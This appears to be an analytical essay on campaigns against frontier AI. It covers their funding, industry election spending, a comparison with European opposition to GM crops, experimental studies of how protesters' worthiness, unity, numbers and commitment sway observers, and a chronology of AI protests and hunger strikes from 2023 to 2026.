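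ControlAI's leaders think money would win public support too. In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour give themselves about a 10% chance of winning an international ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI) with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. They argue that lack of awareness is the main obstacle, because most people who hear the danger explained plainly agree that nobody should build ASI. They also expect their campaign to cost less than those on abortion or marijuana, because almost nobody favours human extinction.

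The percentages deserve little weight. A reader of *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* objected that their only support was a footnote saying they came mostly from gut feeling. The argument about awareness is more interesting but has two problems. Most Americans Quinnipiac polled in September were already at least somewhat worried about human survival, so many people have heard of the danger without joining a campaign. People also disagree about whether the danger is real and what they would give up to avoid it, even though nobody wants to die, so a well-funded opponent would have plenty of opportunity to persuade them.

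Miotti and colleagues expect a $50 million budget to buy about 2 billion ad views, along with other work. They think people need to see each message at least 7 to 10 times to remember it. If every view went to an American adult, that would average seven or eight views per adult, enough for only one message.

The Future of Life Institute is far richer than any of the protest groups. According to its *Finances*, it spent $46.2 million in 2025, about 77 times what PauseAI had spent in its whole existence. It gave $26.7 million of this in grants to other charities and spent $5.8 million on media and outreach. The institute raised little that year and drew on an endowment that came partly from a 2021 gift by the programmer Vitalik Buterin, its largest donor by far.

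### What the industry has spent

The companies' allies have spent most visibly on elections, mainly through Leading the Future. It is a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not give money to candidates. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported in April that the committee and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders gave all of the $25 million that Leading the Future itself raised that quarter.

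Some of the industry's money goes on persuading the public directly. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, would run a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rules in place of state ones. A former White House official started another campaign, worth $100 million, to promote President Trump's AI policies during the midterms, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*.

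Lobbying costs the industry less and attracts less notice. In Britain, lgonza found that ministers had at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters over roughly the period of ControlAI's campaign, and about one with ControlAI. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings at the ministry responsible for AI, more than all non-industry groups combined.

In American elections, however, the side that wants stricter rules was at least as well funded as the other. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, a network that supports candidates who favour regulation, spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Public First's funders include Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei, and Leading the Future's include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. The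 contest is therefore partly between rival AI companies, as well as between campaigners and the industry.

The election results offer little evidence that money buys agreement. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races and Public First's won 10 of 17, but Leading the Future had backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that in competitive races most of the money from AI and cryptocurrency committees went to losing candidates. In South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points, the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham, lost even though two pro-industry committees spent $4.8 million backing her, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

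Money did not reliably help the other side either. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, ran for Congress in a Democratic primary. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores and Leading the Future spent $8 million in opposition, but Bores lost. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as saying afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". This is a consoling thing for a losing candidate to say, but it may also be accurate, since spending tens of millions of dollars on one primary makes news whoever wins.

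Many things besides AI decided these races. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and that voters were angry about living costs and the war in Iran. It suggests that heavy spending may have galvanised the opposition in some races. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described AI committees changing tactics as they faced a backlash from both parties. Bot Mutiny notes that by late October only 5% of the committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. At least in this respect, public opinion seems to have influenced the spending more than the reverse.

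In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Something else has outweighed any goodwill the industry's advertising created. Most of the worry predates the campaigners' spending, so that spending explains little of it. Even if the Future of Life Institute had aimed all its 2025 media spending at Americans, it would have spent about two cents per adult.

This doesn't prove that money is useless, because nobody knows what voters would think of AI if the industry had spent nothing, or how many lawmakers would have heard of superintelligence if ControlAI had no paid staff. The money has clearly increased visibility through meetings, advertisements, local groups and news coverage, but evidence that it has increased public agreement is much harder to find.

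### The charge that the protests are manufactured

Taking money from rich people also gives opponents something to attack. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, an article on marches outside OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026, Eastman (2026) put "protests" in quotation marks, suggesting that somebody staged the anger. Other critics blame wealthy donors, rival companies or foreign governments for staging it. PauseAI complains that parts of the industry portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants.

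Most campaigns that last have somebody paying for organisers, T-shirts and coaches, as resource mobilisation theory would predict. The damaging claim is that the concern would not exist without the money. In the Medicare case, a union federation organised elderly people over medical bills they already had. Similarly, most American voters were already worried about AI when PauseAI consisted of a few volunteers.

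The Future of Life Institute replies that it takes no money from governments or from any company building advanced AI, that Buterin's gift came without conditions, and that he has no role in its decisions. Buterin also cannot threaten to withhold next year's funding, because he has already handed over an endowment. Another past donor, Jaan Tallinn, does sit on the board, as one of five directors under the same conflict-of-interest rules. The reply is a good answer to the charge of company or government influence, but the institute still owes much of its size to one rich man.

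Public First is more exposed to suspicion because Anthropic competes with the companies whose leaders and investors fund Leading the Future. A sceptic can easily suspect Anthropic of wanting rules that would hurt its rivals more than itself. PauseAI's best defence is that it has little money, but it is asking donors for ten times as much. If they agree, it will be able to organise more people but will look less like a group of worried amateurs. McCarthy and Zald warned of dilemmas like this, where an action that serves one of a movement's aims hinders another.

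Researchers could test whether learning about funders changes people's minds by showing everyone the same protest, telling only half of them who paid for it, and then asking separately about the protesters and their demand. The two answers might well differ, since a person can distrust a donor and still want AI companies to meet safety standards.

The midterms offer only indirect evidence, and it concerns candidates. In Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Bores calls an alliance with the worst parts of the AI industry "kryptonite for a campaign". He had a strong motive to say so, having lost to a candidate whom that industry had helped. But 10 of the 17 candidates Public First backed won, so voters did not punish all money from AI companies alike. Either the source of the money mattered less to voters than Bores thinks, or few of them knew about it.

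### A poorer side that won

In the late 1990s European campaigners beat a much richer industry over genetically modified (GM) crops, plants whose DNA scientists have altered directly. A decade earlier most Europeans had hardly heard of the technology. GM crops arrived on the European market in 1996, during the mad cow disease scandal, and in February 1997 scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. Press coverage grew and turned hostile. Between 1996 and 1999 opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51% to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

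Several countries soon banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. The British chain Iceland did so in March 1998, and other large chains followed within about a year. In June 1999 five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which began a de facto moratorium that lasted several years. By 2018 European farmers were growing less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops, while American farmers were growing more than 70 million.

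The GM seed industry lost to campaigners despite having plenty of money. Worldwide sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999. Monsanto, the best-known producer, was worth more than $25 billion and spent $5 million on a single European advertising campaign in 1998. The campaigners mostly held small, theatrical protests, such as occupying Monsanto's offices dressed as superheroes.

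The campaigners had little money, but they had established environmental organisations, farmers, consumer groups and churches on their side, and Green parties sat in several national governments. McCarthy and Zald would count labour, legitimacy and elite support as resources, so the case is evidence against the idea that the bigger budget wins, but not against their theory. The case is harder to reconcile with the idea that technical arguments drive opinion, because neither mad cow disease nor Dolly the sheep had any logical connection with GM food, and the scientific consensus is that GM food is safe.

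There are reasons to expect something similar with AI. The public was worried before the campaigns began, as it was in many of the European countries that later resisted GM crops. Small protests can still make the news. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, spoke in London in May 2023, the BBC and *Time* both reported a small protest outside. The AI industry also seemed to be spending less on lobbying in 2023 than the biotechnology companies had.

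That last comparison has since reversed. Biotechnology companies spent over $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. By April 2026, Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised about $140 million in well under a year, for elections alone. The older sum would be larger in today's dollars, and lobbying differs from election spending, but the AI industry can no longer be called the weaker of the two.

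In 2023, the biggest difference between the campaigns against AI and GM crops was that AI campaigners lacked allies in power. No governing party supported a pause. They now have more allies in Congress. After the midterms, Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said that the new Democratic majority in the House must protect Americans from "AI billionaires", according to Miller and colleagues. President Trump still opposes slowing AI down, and the fear of losing a race with China, which had no equivalent in the debate over GM crops, gives other politicians a reason to agree with him.

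Shoppers also had little to lose by rejecting GM food, which was at best slightly cheaper. Many people use AI every day and like what it does for them, so campaigners have to explain that a pause on new models would let people keep the ones they have. AI also has no equivalent of the supermarkets. Developers give many of their products away and have been willing to lose money for years, so a boycott is a weak threat.

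The European campaigners could also win one country at a time. A government that banned a GM crop kept it out of its own fields, and each ban made the next easier. If an American state restricted the training of AI models, the companies would probably move to another state, and its residents would still live with the resulting systems. Data centres are much more like GM crops in this respect, because a town can keep one out by refusing it.

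## How worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment affect observers

Most people see a protest only in a news report or a clip on their phone. They may not hear the argument for the protesters' demand, but they can see who turned up and how those people behaved. From this they can judge Tilly's four qualities: worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment (WUNC). Experiments since 2015 support part of Tilly's idea that these qualities sway onlookers, and suggest that politicians and ordinary citizens look for different things in a crowd.

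### The signs and what they are evidence of

| Quality | Visible signs | What an onlooker may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Sober behaviour, neat clothes, clergy, dignitaries, mothers with children | These are respectable people who deserve a hearing |
| Unity | Matching badges or banners, marching in ranks, singing and chanting | They agree on what they want |
| Numbers | Headcounts, signatures on petitions, full streets | Many people share this view, including some who stayed at home |
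| Commitment | Braving bad weather, resisting repression, giving up money or comfort, old and disabled people taking part | They will keep going, and may vote on this issue |

The signs in the table come from Tilly, who stressed that they vary from place to place. Zimbabweans and Canadians cannot show worthiness in the same way, because each country has its own political history. For example, a priest at the front of a march will suggest worthiness only to people who respect priests.

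Tilly (1993), in *Social Movements as Historically Specific Clusters of Political Performances*, traced this style of protest to Britain between the 1760s and the 1820s, when campaigners against slavery, for Catholic rights and for parliamentary reform were learning to hold mass meetings and marches. The authorities' standard answers to inconvenient demands were that the complainers were a handful of malcontents, that most people in the same position disagreed with them, that they threatened public order, and that unscrupulous people were manipulating them. A large, orderly march behind a single slogan was evidence against most of these charges. The claim that rich donors have manufactured the protests against AI is a modern version of the manipulation charge.

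A display of all four qualities also suggests that the protesters could cause trouble later. They may vote as a bloc, and in Tilly's account they might abandon lawful methods if the authorities refused to bargain. That gives politicians a reason to take a crowd seriously even if they dislike its cause.

Tilly based the idea on history, mostly British and French, and did not test whether onlookers respond to the four qualities. Tilly admitted that the essay was "long on assertion and short on evidence". Ebbinghaus (2024) disputes some of the history, arguing in *Decoupling social movements from modernity* that the German Peasants' Revolt of 1524 and 1525 already met Tilly's criteria for a modern social movement. If so, people used such displays long before they could threaten anyone with their votes.

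### Whether one quality can replace another

Tilly multiplied the four qualities, but also thought one could compensate for another, so a small group could make up for its size with great determination.

These two ideas are compatible, as some invented scores show. If onlookers rate each quality from 0 to 10 and the ratings are multiplied, a middling movement that gets 5 for everything scores 625. A small, devoted one that gets 1 for numbers, 8 for worthiness and 10 each for unity and commitment scores 800. If its members then smash some windows and its worthiness falls to 1, its score drops to 100. If the ratings were added instead, the middling movement would score 20 and the devoted one would drop from 29 to 22, so it would still be ahead.

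Researchers can test whether observers multiply or add worthiness and numbers when they judge a protest. If they multiply them, a larger crowd should increase support for a peaceful march much more than for a violent one. If they add them, it should increase support for both by the same amount.

### What television shows

Wouters and Walgrave kept diversity, their fifth quality, separate from unity because protesters can agree on a demand without having much else in common. Old people at a youth demonstration add diversity, and so do left-wing and right-wing voters who march together.

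To find out how protesters come across on television, researchers collected 544 evening news reports of protests in Brussels from 2003 to 2010. Police recorded 4,582 protests there in those years, so most never appeared on these programmes. Five people watched every report and scored the protesters from 1 to 5 on each quality, for a maximum total of 25 per quality. Unity averaged 18.9 and commitment 17.9, and neither varied much. Numbers and diversity averaged only about 12.5.

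Wouters and Walgrave suggest that journalists assume protesters agree with each other and care about their cause, and so mention these qualities only in unusual cases. Reports usually stated the size of the crowd. The coders' scores were subjective by design, and the study did not measure whether viewers were persuaded. But if news reports elsewhere are similar, a campaigner probably gains less from more matching banners than from a larger or more varied crowd.

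Campaigners can also claim these five qualities for themselves. *We Won't Be Divided, We Stand United!* (2024) analysed 2,849 Twitter and Facebook messages from movement organisations to see how far they did so.

### What moves politicians

In the spring of 2015, researchers visited 269 Belgian politicians in their offices for an experiment by Wouters and Walgrave. That was 65% of the politicians contacted, a very high response rate for such busy people. Most were members of the national and regional parliaments, but a dozen ministers and six party leaders also took part. Each politician watched two invented television reports, about a minute long, of a march in Brussels for a clearer and more humane asylum procedure.

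The demand was the same in every report. The other details varied in five ways, which made 32 versions:

- Numbers. The march drew either about 500 people, far fewer than expected, or more than 5,000, which was more than expected.
- Unity. Everyone had come with one message about asylum policy, or some had come to call for peace in Syria.
- Worthiness. The march was calm, or it ended with broken shop windows and arrests.
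- Commitment. The protesters had marched ten days earlier and planned to march again the next week, or they had no further plans. The uncommitted version included a man standing with his hands in his pockets.
- Diversity. Belgians and a variety of associations marched next to the asylum-seekers, or nearly all the marchers were undocumented migrants.

After each report, the politicians rated from 0 to 10 how important the issue was, how much they agreed with the protesters and how strongly they intended to act, for example by asking a question in parliament.

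Numbers and unity had the broadest effects. The large crowd raised importance by 0.35 points, agreement by 0.28 and the intention to act by 0.44. Unity raised them by 0.28, 0.35 and 0.35. Calm behaviour raised agreement by 0.38 but made no clear difference to the other two. Commitment may have raised importance slightly, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. Diversity had no significant effect.

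These effects are real but small. An average rise of 0.35 points is equivalent to 35 in every 100 politicians moving up by one point and the other 65 not moving. A march with all four of Tilly's qualities scored an average of 6.4 for agreement, compared with 5.3 for a march with none.

The politicians' existing beliefs made far more difference than the four qualities did. The statistical model predicts that a French-speaking, left-wing specialist in asylum with the most favourable views would rate agreement at 8.6, while a politician who was the opposite in every respect would rate it at 2.4. This 6.2-point gap is more than five times the effect of all four qualities together. Wouters and Walgrave also ran 48 tests of whether the qualities worked better on some kinds of politician than on others, and found no significant differences. Hostile politicians therefore seem to move about as far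 as favourable ones, although they start much lower on the scale.

The design has some weaknesses. The reports on the larger march also said that turnout had beaten expectations, so surprise may explain part of the effect of numbers. Each politician saw two opposite reports in a row, so some may have guessed what the researchers were comparing. Politicians also often don't do what they say they will.

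A later experiment in the same country casts some doubt on the importance of numbers. Leuschner (2024), in *Experimental Evidence from Belgium on Local Politicians’ Engagement with Protests*, asked 1,003 local politicians to imagine a protest about housing in their own municipality. The protest had either 10 or 500 people, who either chanted peacefully or included some squatting in an empty house and disturbing the neighbours. They demanded either a specific policy, converting a vacant office block into affordable homes, or an end to the housing crisis.

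Peacefulness mattered most. It made politicians more willing to listen to the protesters, meet them and raise the issue within their party. A crowd of 500 made politicians more likely to raise the issue with party colleagues and to call in the police, but no more likely to listen or hold a meeting. A specific demand was no more effective than a vague one.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their conflicting results. Wouters and Walgrave measured opinions and intentions about an issue, while Leuschner mostly measured how politicians would treat the protesters. A mayor may agree that housing deserves attention but still find it hard to meet with 500 people. The experiments also differ in what counts as a large crowd. In the asylum reports, 500 people counted as a disappointing turnout, but in most Flemish municipalities that number would be extraordinary.

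Leuschner also asked the politicians what share of the protesters they believed were their own voters, and the average answer was 29%. A large crowd raised it by only 2.4 percentage points, which could be chance, while peaceful behaviour raised it most. This fits poorly with the idea that politicians respect large crowds because they see them as a source of votes. Politicians seem to care more about whose voters the protesters are. In another experiment, with 1,124 local politicians in Sweden, *Asymmetric Responsiveness* found that left-wing politicians responded more to protests than right-wing ones did, and favoured protesters who shared their policy preferences.

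Leuschner's experiment also provides a weak test of Tilly's idea that these qualities multiply each other's effects. A crowd that was both large and peaceful did not make politicians significantly more responsive than the separate effects of size and peacefulness would predict, which looks more like addition. But each of the eight versions of the story had only about 125 readers, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

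### What moves ordinary citizens

The two studies of citizens in *The Persuasive Power of Protest* also used altered television news. Belgians saw an asylum march, and Americans saw a Black Lives Matter protest. Wouters described the Belgian sample as representative of the country's citizens in an earlier conference version, *Getting Public Opinion on their Side?*

In both countries, viewers were more supportive when the protesters were diverse, behaved worthily and acted in unison. Numbers and commitment did not consistently increase support. Viewers' existing attitudes again strongly influenced how they felt about the protesters.

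| Quality | Belgian politicians | Belgian and American citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Worthiness | Raised agreement only | Raised support |
| Unity | Raised importance, agreement and intention to act | Raised support |
| Numbers | Raised importance, agreement and intention to act | Not among the consistent effects |
| Commitment | Possible small effect on importance | Not among the consistent effects |
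| Diversity | No significant effect | Raised support |

Politicians and citizens respond similarly to unity and, to some extent, worthiness, but differently to numbers and diversity. One likely reason is that politicians seeking re-election need to know how many people care about an issue. Ordinary viewers don't need votes, and may be asking themselves whether they would want to stand next to the protesters, which the size of the crowd doesn't help them decide.

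The contrast between politicians and citizens is plausible but not firmly established. It rests on separate experiments that asked different questions, and an effect that is clear in one study and unclear in another may be the same size in both groups. Leuschner's results also weaken the claim that politicians respond to numbers. A better test would show politicians and citizens the same reports in the same week and ask them the same questions.

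The studies of citizens measured support for the demonstrators, not agreement with their demand. If the public already agrees with a campaign's demand but doesn't like the campaigners, gaining that support may be more useful than gaining more agreement.

### Identification as the linking step

Wouters's explanation for these effects is that a protest's features change how much viewers identify with the protesters, which in turn changes how much they support them. Viewers identify with protesters when they see them as people like themselves or feel that they belong on the same side.

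Two news items based on the asylum scripts show how this is supposed to work. Both describe a calm march of about 500 people in Brussels with one demand, a faster and clearer asylum procedure. They differ only in who is marching. In item A the marchers are mainly undocumented migrants, with Afghan and African asylum-seekers at the front. In item B a wide range of associations has joined, and Belgians walk beside the asylum-seekers.

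A Belgian schoolteacher might see either item, chosen at random. The demand and the arguments for it are the same in both. The teacher may sympathise with the marchers in item A, but they are strangers with a problem the teacher will never have. In item B, the teacher notices a woman who could be a colleague. The march now looks like something that people like the teacher do, which makes it easier to support.

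Researchers estimate how much of an effect passes through a step such as identification by splitting the effect into parts. Suppose viewers of item B score 1 point higher on identification than viewers of item A, and 0.5 points higher on support. Suppose also that among people who saw the same item, each extra point of identification goes with 0.3 points more support. Identification then accounts for 1 × 0.3 = 0.3 of the 0.5 points, and the other 0.2 must come about some other way. For example, viewers of item B might think the marchers are more likely to win.

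These numbers are invented, but in the American study, too, identification accounted for only part of the effect of the protest's features.

The evidence that identifying with protesters leads people to support them is weaker than the evidence for the effects of the features themselves. The researcher randomly assigned which crowd each viewer saw, but could not randomly assign whether viewers identified with it. Viewers who already liked the protesters for some other reason may have said afterwards that they identified with them. It is reasonable to think that identification comes before support, as the theory holds, but the experiment does not prove it.

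### From liking protesters to joining them

Another group of researchers studied whether bystanders who rate a movement highly on Tilly's four qualities are also more willing to join it. They built WUNC-12, a 12-item questionnaire that measures how worthy, united, numerous and committed a movement seems. After checking that it measured these impressions reliably, they used it in three online experiments.

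People gave higher WUNC ratings to movements that focused on a single issue and had members from varied backgrounds, and they said they were more willing to take part in them. The ratings predicted this willingness and appeared to be how a movement's focus and membership affected it. People who rated a movement highly also tended to see it as legitimate and likely to be effective.

The WUNC-12 results favour recruiting different kinds of people behind one demand, which combines diversity with unity. Organisers often try to attract a wider range of people by adding demands instead, with one speaker for each cause. The asylum reports also suggest that this can do harm, since the disunited protesters lost support among politicians by adding a call for peace in Syria, even though no Belgian politician opposed it.

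But people who say in an online survey that they would join a movement may not actually do so. As with identification, the link between high ratings and willingness to join could also run the other way, because people who already want to join a movement have a motive to see it as worthy and united.

### Whether the results carry over to AI

These experiments concerned asylum, policing and housing, not AI. Most people had opinions on those issues long before researchers showed them a protest.

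The best reason to expect larger effects with AI comes from Wouters and Walgrave, who considered asylum a hard test. Politicians had argued about it for years and held firm views, which a minute of television was unlikely to change. Protests about newer issues should have more effect. Many people hold their views of AI policy loosely, so a likeable or unlikeable crowd might shift them.

On the other hand, the signs may work partly because the protest is familiar. Americans watching a Black Lives Matter protest know who the two sides are and roughly where they themselves stand. Someone seeing a march about superintelligence for the first time may not know what sort of people would attend, and might judge the marchers by whatever looks familiar, such as a political group's banner. The march could then attract or repel people along party lines.

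Some evidence suggests that public support depends a great deal on which movement is protesting, even when the behaviour is the same. In a survey experiment in the Netherlands, De Kleer, De Vries and van Teutem found that the same protest action won more public support when critics of environmental policy carried it out than when environmentalists did. A march against AI companies may therefore win more or less support than an equally worthy, united and varied march about something else.

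Of the four qualities, worthiness seems the most likely to carry over to campaigns against frontier AI. In *An experimental study of support for protest causes and tactics*, 13,301 Australians read about protests by environmentalists, opponents of lockdowns or "sovereign citizens", who deny that the law applies to them. Whatever the issue, respondents were more likely to oppose protesters who blocked traffic or fought the police than those who marched peacefully. Since this preference held for three such different causes, it probably holds for AI as well.

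The effect of diversity is harder to predict. Most of the marchers in the asylum reports were poor and foreign, and they were asking for help for themselves. Belgians marching beside them showed that the cause had support outside the group that stood to benefit. Campaigners against frontier AI say that everyone is in danger, so there is no obvious outside group whose support would surprise observers. Still, a crowd of only programmers could make the issue look like a dispute within one profession, and the presence of farmers or nurses would help counter that impression.

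All these experiments asked people to pay attention to a protest and then asked for their opinion straight away, so the results may not hold for real passers-by, who are on their way somewhere. In *Beyond Persuasion*, researchers in Berlin addressed this by sending pedestrians along randomly chosen routes, either past one of three large Fridays for Future climate strikes or away from it. The paper reports no detectable change in the pedestrians' climate attitudes, voting intentions or sense of what other people approve of, but those who had passed a strike donated substantially more to climate causes immediately afterwards.

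This does not contradict the television experiments, which compared one kind of protest with another rather than with no protest. But it suggests that even a large, well-known movement may persuade few passers-by. Germans had heard about climate change for decades, so perhaps there was little left to persuade them of, whereas a march about AI might tell passers-by something new. Wouters (2025) calls the effect of protest on public opinion "critically overlooked" in *Protest, Public opinion and Electoral preferences*, a proposal for a five-year research project. The small number of experiments supports this claim, although funding proposals usually describe their subject as neglected.

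The donations may matter more to AI campaigners than the lack of change in attitudes, because these campaigners have more trouble getting people to act than getting them to agree. If marches against AI worked as the Berlin strikes did, they would be a good opportunity to raise money, even though they would do little to persuade people.

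## Marches and hunger strikes against AI companies

Street protests against AI companies grew from a handful of people in 2023 to several hundred, perhaps 1,000, in late 2026. Some marchers fear human extinction, and others object to what AI is already doing to jobs, art and the environment. Both groups want the companies to slow down, but they hope a slowdown will achieve different things.

### From five protesters to hundreds

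PauseAI counts a protest on 23 May 2023 at Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels as its first public action. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Volpicelli (2023), in *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, found five members there, one with a placard that called a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable. They wanted governments to hold a summit on the risks and to pause AI development until they were prepared, according to PauseAI (2023). A year later, just before an AI summit in Seoul, the group coordinated protests on several continents. These took place in thirteen countries according to Gordon (2024), in *Why Protesters Are Demanding Pause on AI Development*, and twelve according to PauseAI. About 20 people attended the London protest, according to ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024).

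Three men went on hunger strike in September 2025. One of them, Guido Reichstadter, sat outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters next to a sign that counted the days. He had fasted for two weeks over climate change in 2022. He wanted Anthropic to stop endangering lives and to use its resources to halt the AI race through international negotiations, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025). His fast lasted 30 days. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) notes that Business Insider and The Verge covered the strikes, but the companies did not respond.

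The other two, Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet, fasted outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi fainted and stopped within about a week, on the advice of two doctors. Google never made the commitment they wanted, which was to stop releasing models if every other company agreed to stop. Understanding AI reports that Trazzi still considers the strike a success. Four months later, a journalist asked Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies joined, and Hassabis replied, "I think so." But there is no evidence that the strike prompted his answer, which did not commit Google to anything.

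Marches became much larger in 2026. A PauseAI protest in London in summer 2025 attracted a few dozen people, and earlier American protests about AI safety drew closer to 25. In February 2026, about 300 people marched with PauseAI and Pull the Plug around King's Cross in London, where several AI companies have offices. Three weeks later, about 200 marched in San Francisco with Stop the AI Race. Futurism reported that they included former tech workers and members of QuitGPT, another grassroots group. An even larger San Francisco march followed in July, and *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) includes pictures of its huge shared banners.

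The next San Francisco march, on 17 September, was far smaller, although the Dreamforce technology conference had brought about 43,000 people to the city. *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (Africanews, 2026) reported "dozens" of marchers, and *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reported about two dozen. The timing may explain much of the drop, since this march began on a Thursday morning and the larger ones in both cities that year were on Saturdays.

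Alarming news seems to have brought in volunteers faster than any march did. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*, a reprint of an October 2026 Guardian report, PauseAI's weekly volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 after the July incident at OpenAI. They reached 681 in the week when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

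In late November Elliot Callender, aged 22, began a new hunger strike outside Anthropic in protest at recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Callender also demanded, among other things, that Anthropic spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty (Davis, *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI*). A second person joined on the second day, and on Thanksgiving several others sat with Callender around a table of empty plates. Callender said that a fast of more than 40 days would be bad press for the company (Tom's Hardware, *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*). Such pressure works only if the public notices and sympathises. Callender was still fasting on 2 December, the tenth day (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*).

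The last large march of the period took place in London on 5 December. Pull the Plug organised it with more than 30 other groups, and the organisers called it one of the largest demonstrations against AI so far, according to LaPresse's *Londra, protesta contro l'IA* (2026).

| Date | Place | Organiser | Demand | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Brussels | PauseAI | A summit on AI risks and a pause | Volpicelli: 5 |
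| 13 May 2024 | London, with protests in other cities | PauseAI | A pause | ReadWrite: about 20 |
| September 2025 | San Francisco (hunger strike) | Guido Reichstadter | Anthropic must stop and help to halt the race | The San Francisco Standard: 1 |
| September 2025 | London (hunger strike) | Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet | DeepMind must stop if all other companies do | The San Francisco Standard: 2 |
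| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | Company heads must back a pause; citizens' assemblies | Transformer: about 300 at the peak; Pull the Plug: 500 over the day |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Each company must pause if all others do | Understanding AI: 200; Trazzi, the organiser: nearly 200 |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | The same | Financial Express: about 400; the San Francisco Chronicle: over 200; Hunter: "hundreds" |
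| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | A pause, a global treaty and a local state of emergency | Africanews: "dozens"; Torrez: about two dozen |
| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | A halt to frontier AI development | Yeni Şafak: "hundreds"; ETV Bharat: roughly 1,000 |
| From 23 November 2026 | San Francisco (hunger strike) | Elliot Callender | Anthropic must stop using AI to improve AI | Davis: 1, then 2 |
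| 5 December 2026 | London | Pull the Plug and partners | "People-led regulation" | A News and LaPresse: "hundreds" |

Some of the counts conflict less than they seem to. For the London march in February, 300 is the peak crowd, while Pull the Plug's 500 includes everyone who came at any point, even to the discussion afterwards. "Hundreds" could mean anything from 200 to nearly 1,000. The gap for San Francisco in July is harder to explain, because the Chronicle's "over 200" (from Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*) would be an odd way to describe a crowd of 400.

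The figure of 1,000 for 21 November needs the most caution. ETV Bharat does not say who counted. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) gives the same number next to PauseAI's description of the march as its largest ever, so the figure may have come from the organisers. Even if only a few hundred people marched, London marches would still have grown more than tenfold since May 2024, when about 20 people took part.

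### Different reasons to slow down

Different campaigns marched in London on 21 November and 5 December, both from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Placards at the first march included "Just don't build AGI" (artificial general intelligence), according to Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026). Yeni Şafak reported that marchers told the Turkish news agency Anadolu they feared extinction. One marcher, Alastair, 60, expected humanity to lose control of AI and called the companies' competition "an insane race".

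At a march two weeks later, a bookkeeper named Jacqueline complained that AI was taking jobs, farmland and water while people at the top got rich, according to ETV Bharat. Another marcher, Gigi El-Halaby, objected mainly to corporate power. Opponents of local data centres had travelled from Manchester, Devon and Cardiff, and marchers carried giant puppets of the technology billionaires Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg.

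The February march combined all these concerns. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, mentioned the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that makes paperclips out of everything, including people. A group of picture-book authors and illustrators feared that AI would replace them, and one had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". Other marchers talked about the water that data centres use. Outside Meta's office, the host asked whether the crowd trusted technology companies to protect their jobs, their data and their children, and they shouted "no" each time.

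The San Francisco marchers also had mixed motives. In March, several speakers talked about chatbots that encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, but most of the people Understanding AI's reporter met were mainly worried about AI taking over. In July, some marchers blamed AI for rising rents.

Protesters can all sincerely chant "slow down", but different things would satisfy them. Illustrators might stop marching if companies had to pay for the pictures they use to train AI. Opponents of a data centre might stop if the company built it somewhere else. Neither change would reassure someone who expects AI to kill everyone. A worldwide pause on training larger models would still leave illustrators competing with the image generators that already exist.

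Some marchers' proposals conflict. Andy, a musician at the February march, suggested licensing AI so that people could use it only for legitimate purposes. Stop the AI Race would let people keep using today's systems and pause only the training of more capable ones, according to Hindustan Times. Andy's plan would take away some of the AI that people use now, which the group has promised not to do.

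### Whether the coalition can last

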